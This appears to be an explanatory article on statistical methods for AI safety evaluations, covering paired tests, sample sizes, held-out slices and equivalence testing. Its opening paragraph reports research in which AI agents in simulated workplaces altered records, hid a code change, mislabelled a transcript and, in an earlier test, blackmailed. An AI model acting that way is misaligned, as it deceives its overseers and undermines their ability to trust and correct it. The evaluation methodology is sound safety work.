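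In later work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, after the company had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, researchers searched for failures in a wide range of simulated workplaces. They found agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Because these cases came from a search for failures, an evaluator who turned them into a test set would have to rerun the failing models before comparing them with a successor.

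## How would a valid comparison be run from start to finish?

The running example starts again with an evaluator who has 100 templates with 20 prompts each and hasn't looked at any scores. This time, 12 of the templates are medical instead of five, which leaves enough medical prompts for both halves of a split. The evaluator suspects that the update made New worse on some kind of prompt but doesn't know which.

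### Deciding what to claim

The evaluator first writes down the claim that a significant result would support, which is that New fails more often than Old on prompts of some kind X. The null hypothesis is that New fails no more often than Old on X. A one-sided test is suitable because only a rise in the failure rate would delay the release.

The evaluator also decides whether the main claim is only about the prompts in the test set or about new ones. A claim about new prompts is more useful for a release, and its unit of analysis is the template. The evaluator has to choose before computing a p-value for either claim, because someone who has seen both p-values can easily find a reason to prefer the smaller one.

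### How many prompts?

The number of prompts depends on the smallest rise worth detecting, δ, and on the share of prompts where the versions disagree, p_d. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the held-out slice needs

n = (1.645 √p_d + 0.842 √(p_d − δ²))² / δ²

independent prompts. The 1.645 comes from the cut-off and the 0.842 from the required power. To detect a rise of 5 points when the versions disagree on 10% of prompts, the evaluator needs about 245. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a simpler formula with one variance throughout, which comes to 241.

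A 5-point rise with 10% disagreement means that New alone fails on 7.5% of the prompts and Old alone on 2.5%. The evaluator would expect about 25 disagreements, split three to one. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, reports that detecting a three-to-one split with a two-sided exact test requires about 30 disagreements. *Qistas* increased its refusal test from 30 to 50 prompt pairs after this calculation.

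The evaluator can estimate the disagreement rate from earlier updates. The rate will rarely be zero, even between identical models. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same model twice with random sampling switched off, and rounding errors in the computation still changed 1.3% of its scores.

Prompts from one template aren't independent, so the evaluator multiplies 245 by the design effect. With a correlation of 0.3 between score differences within a template, the requirements are roughly:

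| Prompts per template | Design effect | Prompts needed | Templates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 245 | 245 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 540 | 108 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 1,640 | 82 |

These figures are for the held-out slice alone. After a split, the evaluator will have six medical templates with 120 prompts, which gives only a 16% chance of detecting a 5-point rise. A better plan would be to search the existing set and then write 108 new medical templates with five prompts each. Each version would answer 540 prompts, for 1,080 responses in total, which takes little work if a language model helps write the templates.

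Correcting for clusters can show that a test that seemed large enough is too small. Kotawala compared the models ranked fourth and fifth on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Their scores differed by 6.6 points, and 432 independent questions would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, and treating subjects as clusters raised the requirement to 13,621 questions.

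Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of multiplying the sample size from a calculator for unpaired data by one minus the correlation to get the sample size for a paired design. With three of the five formulas and tools tested, the shortcut gave about half the correct sample size.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and found 5,604 questions where its score never changed. Dropping those would have kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between it and two compressed versions. This is risky for a safety comparison because a new weakness would appear on prompts that Old always handles safely, and an evaluator who dropped those prompts would never see it.

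### Searching one half and testing the other

Suppose that the release is close and nobody has time to write new templates, so the evaluator goes ahead with the 100 that exist.

1. **Split.** The evaluator randomly assigns whole templates to two halves of 50, with six medical templates in each. Balancing the halves by tag is harmless because the tags don't depend on the scores.
2. **Search.** The evaluator looks for slices in the first half only. On its 120 medical prompts, New alone failed on 17 and Old alone on 3, the widest gap of any tag.
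3. **Freeze.** The evaluator writes down a rule, such as "the prompt asks about a person's symptoms, medicines or treatment", and someone who hasn't seen the scores applies it to the second half. The evaluator also fixes the judge, the tests and the method for the interval.
4. **Test.** The evaluator opens the scores for the second half and runs the tests once.

It helps to put the rules into the analysis code. In Qistas, the code labels any slice with fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample and reports an interval without a test, so nobody can relax the rule when writing up the results.

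The held-out slice is small enough for people to score all 240 responses without knowing which version wrote them. This would be worthwhile because tests on a judge model's raw scores can give too many false alarms even when the judge agrees well with people, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows. For larger sets, Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels on a random sample to estimate and remove the judge's bias. The judge scores may replace only a modest number of human labels. With 30 human labels and 300 judge scores per condition, a judge whose scores have a squared correlation of about 0.4 with the human scores adds as much information as 17 more human labels.

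### One result, two p-values

In the second half, New alone failed on 14 of the 120 medical prompts and Old alone on 4. New's failure rate is therefore 8.3 points higher than Old's, compared with 11.7 points higher in the half where the evaluator found the slice.

The exact sign test treats the 18 disagreements as tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 14 or more heads is 0.015, which is the one-sided p-value. Kübler and colleagues recommend the same test, which they call the "exact one-sided McNemar test", for checking whether a compressed model has become worse.

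Suppose the disagreements come from the six templates as follows:

| Template | New alone failed | Old alone failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 3 |

New did worse on five of the six templates. Six coin tosses give at least five heads 7 times in 64, so the p-value is 0.11.

The p-value of 0.015 supports the claim that New fails more often than Old on these 120 prompts. For that claim, the responses only need to be independent. The test is exact if the two versions are equally likely to fail on each prompt. If New is better on some prompts and worse on others by amounts that cancel, the p-value tends to be too large, which makes a false positive less likely.

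The p-value of 0.11 is too large to support a claim about medical templates that the evaluator didn't write. Much of the evidence comes from template A. Without it, the count would be 8 against 4, and even the test that counts prompts would give a p-value of 0.19. With six templates, the result could have passed the 5% test only if New had done worse on all of them (p = 0.016). The evaluator could have calculated this before running either model.

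The intervals differ in the same way. For the prompts, the Bonett–Price interval for the rise is 1.2 to 15.2 points. This method, which Arawjo recommends for paired yes-or-no scores, adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying the usual formula. For new templates, a clustered standard error corrected for the small number of clusters gives an interval from −5.2 to 21.9 points.

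If the main claim concerned new prompts, the evaluator could report the result like this:

> We searched 40 tags in half of our templates and chose medical prompts. On 120 held-out medical prompts, New's failure rate was 8.3 points higher than Old's (95% interval 1.2 to 15.2, one-sided p = 0.015). These prompts came from only six templates, and New failed more often on five of them (p = 0.11), so we have not shown that New fails more often on medical prompts in general.

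The result for template A gives the developer something specific to fix while someone writes more medical templates.

### Why rare failures need other methods

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, as Anthropic recommends. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to treat the average as approximately following a bell curve. If New fails on none of 100 prompts, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though the evaluator were certain that New never fails.

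Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often different kinds of interval contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% CLT interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

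Two alternatives did well: the Wilson interval for a single proportion, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After k failures in n prompts, the Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution for the failure rate. For no failures in 100 prompts, its upper end is 3.6%, and Wilson's is 3.7%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions and paired comparisons. With few questions, clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. In paired comparisons, all the non-Bayesian methods they tried did poorly on small datasets.

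These experiments favour the Bayesian methods because the researchers drew the true rates from the same distributions that the Bayesian analysis assumes, so Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that Bayesian coverage generally didn't fall below that of CLT-based intervals, which is a weaker result.

The averages also understate the problem for safety evaluations, where most failure rates are near zero. If the true rate is 2%, an evaluator with 100 prompts sees no failures 13% of the time, and the CLT interval then misses the true rate. The CLT interval therefore covers the true rate only about 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the Bayesian interval.

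Bowyer and colleagues agree that the CLT works well enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue that it is hard to know how many prompts this requires, and that the alternatives do no worse on large datasets. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) supports them for single proportions. It finds the CLT interval volatile and too narrow, and the Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals all reasonable.

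There seems to be no direct published reply to Bowyer and colleagues, but Arawjo tested their paired method against others. The Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage, controlled the type I error rate better and ran much faster. Arawjo reports that the Bayesian paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. Bowyer and colleagues average over many true rates, whereas Arawjo emphasises the least favourable cases. Arawjo used 300 replicates for paired comparisons, so each coverage estimate has a standard error of at least 1.3 percentage points, and the lowest of many such estimates will tend to understate the true coverage. Both studies advise against using the CLT or the bootstrap for small datasets, and following that advice matters more in practice than choosing between their preferred methods.

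For p-values, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which offsets the strictness of the exact test by counting only half the probability of the observed result. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, the exact test had about 3 points less power than the mid-p test. For the medical slice, the mid-p value is 0.0096, compared with 0.015 from the exact test. A Bayesian analysis that treats all values of New's share of the disagreements as equally likely beforehand also gives a probability of 0.0096 that the true share is below one half.

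No method can compensate for too few disagreements. A one-sided exact test at the 5% level needs at least five, all of them failures by New alone, and a two-sided test needs six. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a comparison on 60 tasks therefore can't detect an improvement of less than 10 points, however consistent it is.

### When to ask only whether anything changed

The held-out test used only six of the 100 templates in its final step, whereas a cross-fitted global test would use all of them. The global test is the better choice if the evaluator expects many small changes and mainly needs to decide whether to investigate the update further. For example, New might be 3 points worse on half of the tags. Six templates would almost never reveal a change that small on one tag, but a learned direction can combine the evidence from all the affected tags.

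The evaluator would sum the results for each template, keep each template within one fold, and either anchor the direction or correct for the dependence between folds. A significant result would support the claim that New and Old fail at different rates on at least one of the 40 tags. It wouldn't show which tags differ or, unless the test was one-sided, that New was worse.

With a short list of slices, simpler global tests may be enough. Kübler and colleagues compared a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B with the original on six benchmarks. The pooled test, which adds up all the disagreements, gave a p-value of 0.21. A test based on the largest drop gave 0.014, and Fisher's method gave 0.013. So there was evidence that the compressed model got worse on at least one benchmark, but not that it got worse overall. In their simulations, the pooled test had the most power when every benchmark got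 worse, and the largest-drop test had the most when only one did. Cross-fitting is most useful when there are too many features to list, as with embeddings.

### When the test finds nothing

Suppose that New alone had failed on 10 of the held-out medical prompts and Old alone on 8. The one-sided p-value would be 0.41, which would not show that medical safety was unchanged. The 90% interval for the change in failure rate would run from a fall of 4.4 percentage points to a rise of 7.7, so the result would be compatible with a serious problem.

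*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with a threshold, stated in advance, for how large a difference would count as negligible. Singh also compared scores question by question for 1,707 pairs of a model and its compressed version on a particular test. In 145 pairs the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

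An equivalence test reverses the roles of the hypotheses. The evaluator chooses a margin m before seeing the data, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in either direction. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one for each direction, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. If the evaluator only wants to show that New is not much worse, the upper test alone is enough, and is called a non-inferiority test.

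When the true difference is zero, the number of independent prompts needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + z)² × p_d / m²

with z = 0.842 for non-inferiority and 1.282 for equivalence. With a margin of 2 points and 10% disagreement, that is about 1,550 prompts for non-inferiority and 2,140 for equivalence. Singh uses 0.842 for equivalence as well, which gives only 60% power, so the sample sizes in that paper should be about 39% larger. If the update changed nothing, the design effect is 1 and these numbers hold even for clustered prompts. If New got better on some templates and worse on others, the evaluator needs more. In either case, the interval itself has to use a clustered standard error.

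*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether scaffolds, programs that make a model work through a task in several steps, change the model's safety scores. It applied TOST to safety benchmarks, with a margin of 2 points and confidence intervals that account for clustering. Only 4 of 12 comparisons met the standard for equivalence. One scaffold, ReAct, had an overall effect that was both statistically significant (p = 0.017) and equivalent to zero at that margin. Both results can hold because a large dataset can show that a difference is real and also that it is small.

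A fixed margin can be too wide when failures are rare. If Old fails on 1% of prompts, a margin of 2 points allows New to fail almost three times as often. An evaluator might then choose a margin of 0.5 points, which requires 16 times as many prompts at the same disagreement rate.

The evaluator also can't set the margin to the smallest one that the data pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such margins but calls them exclusion bounds, meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large. In the invented result above, the exclusion bound would be 7.7 points. That bound is useful, but few people would call a rate "unchanged" when it could have risen by nearly 8 points.

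Equivalence on the whole test set doesn't imply equivalence on each slice. If 5% of the prompts are medical, a 20-point rise in their failure rate raises the overall rate by only 1 point. An evaluator who wants to report that medical safety is unchanged therefore has to declare a margin for medical prompts and collect enough of them to test against it.
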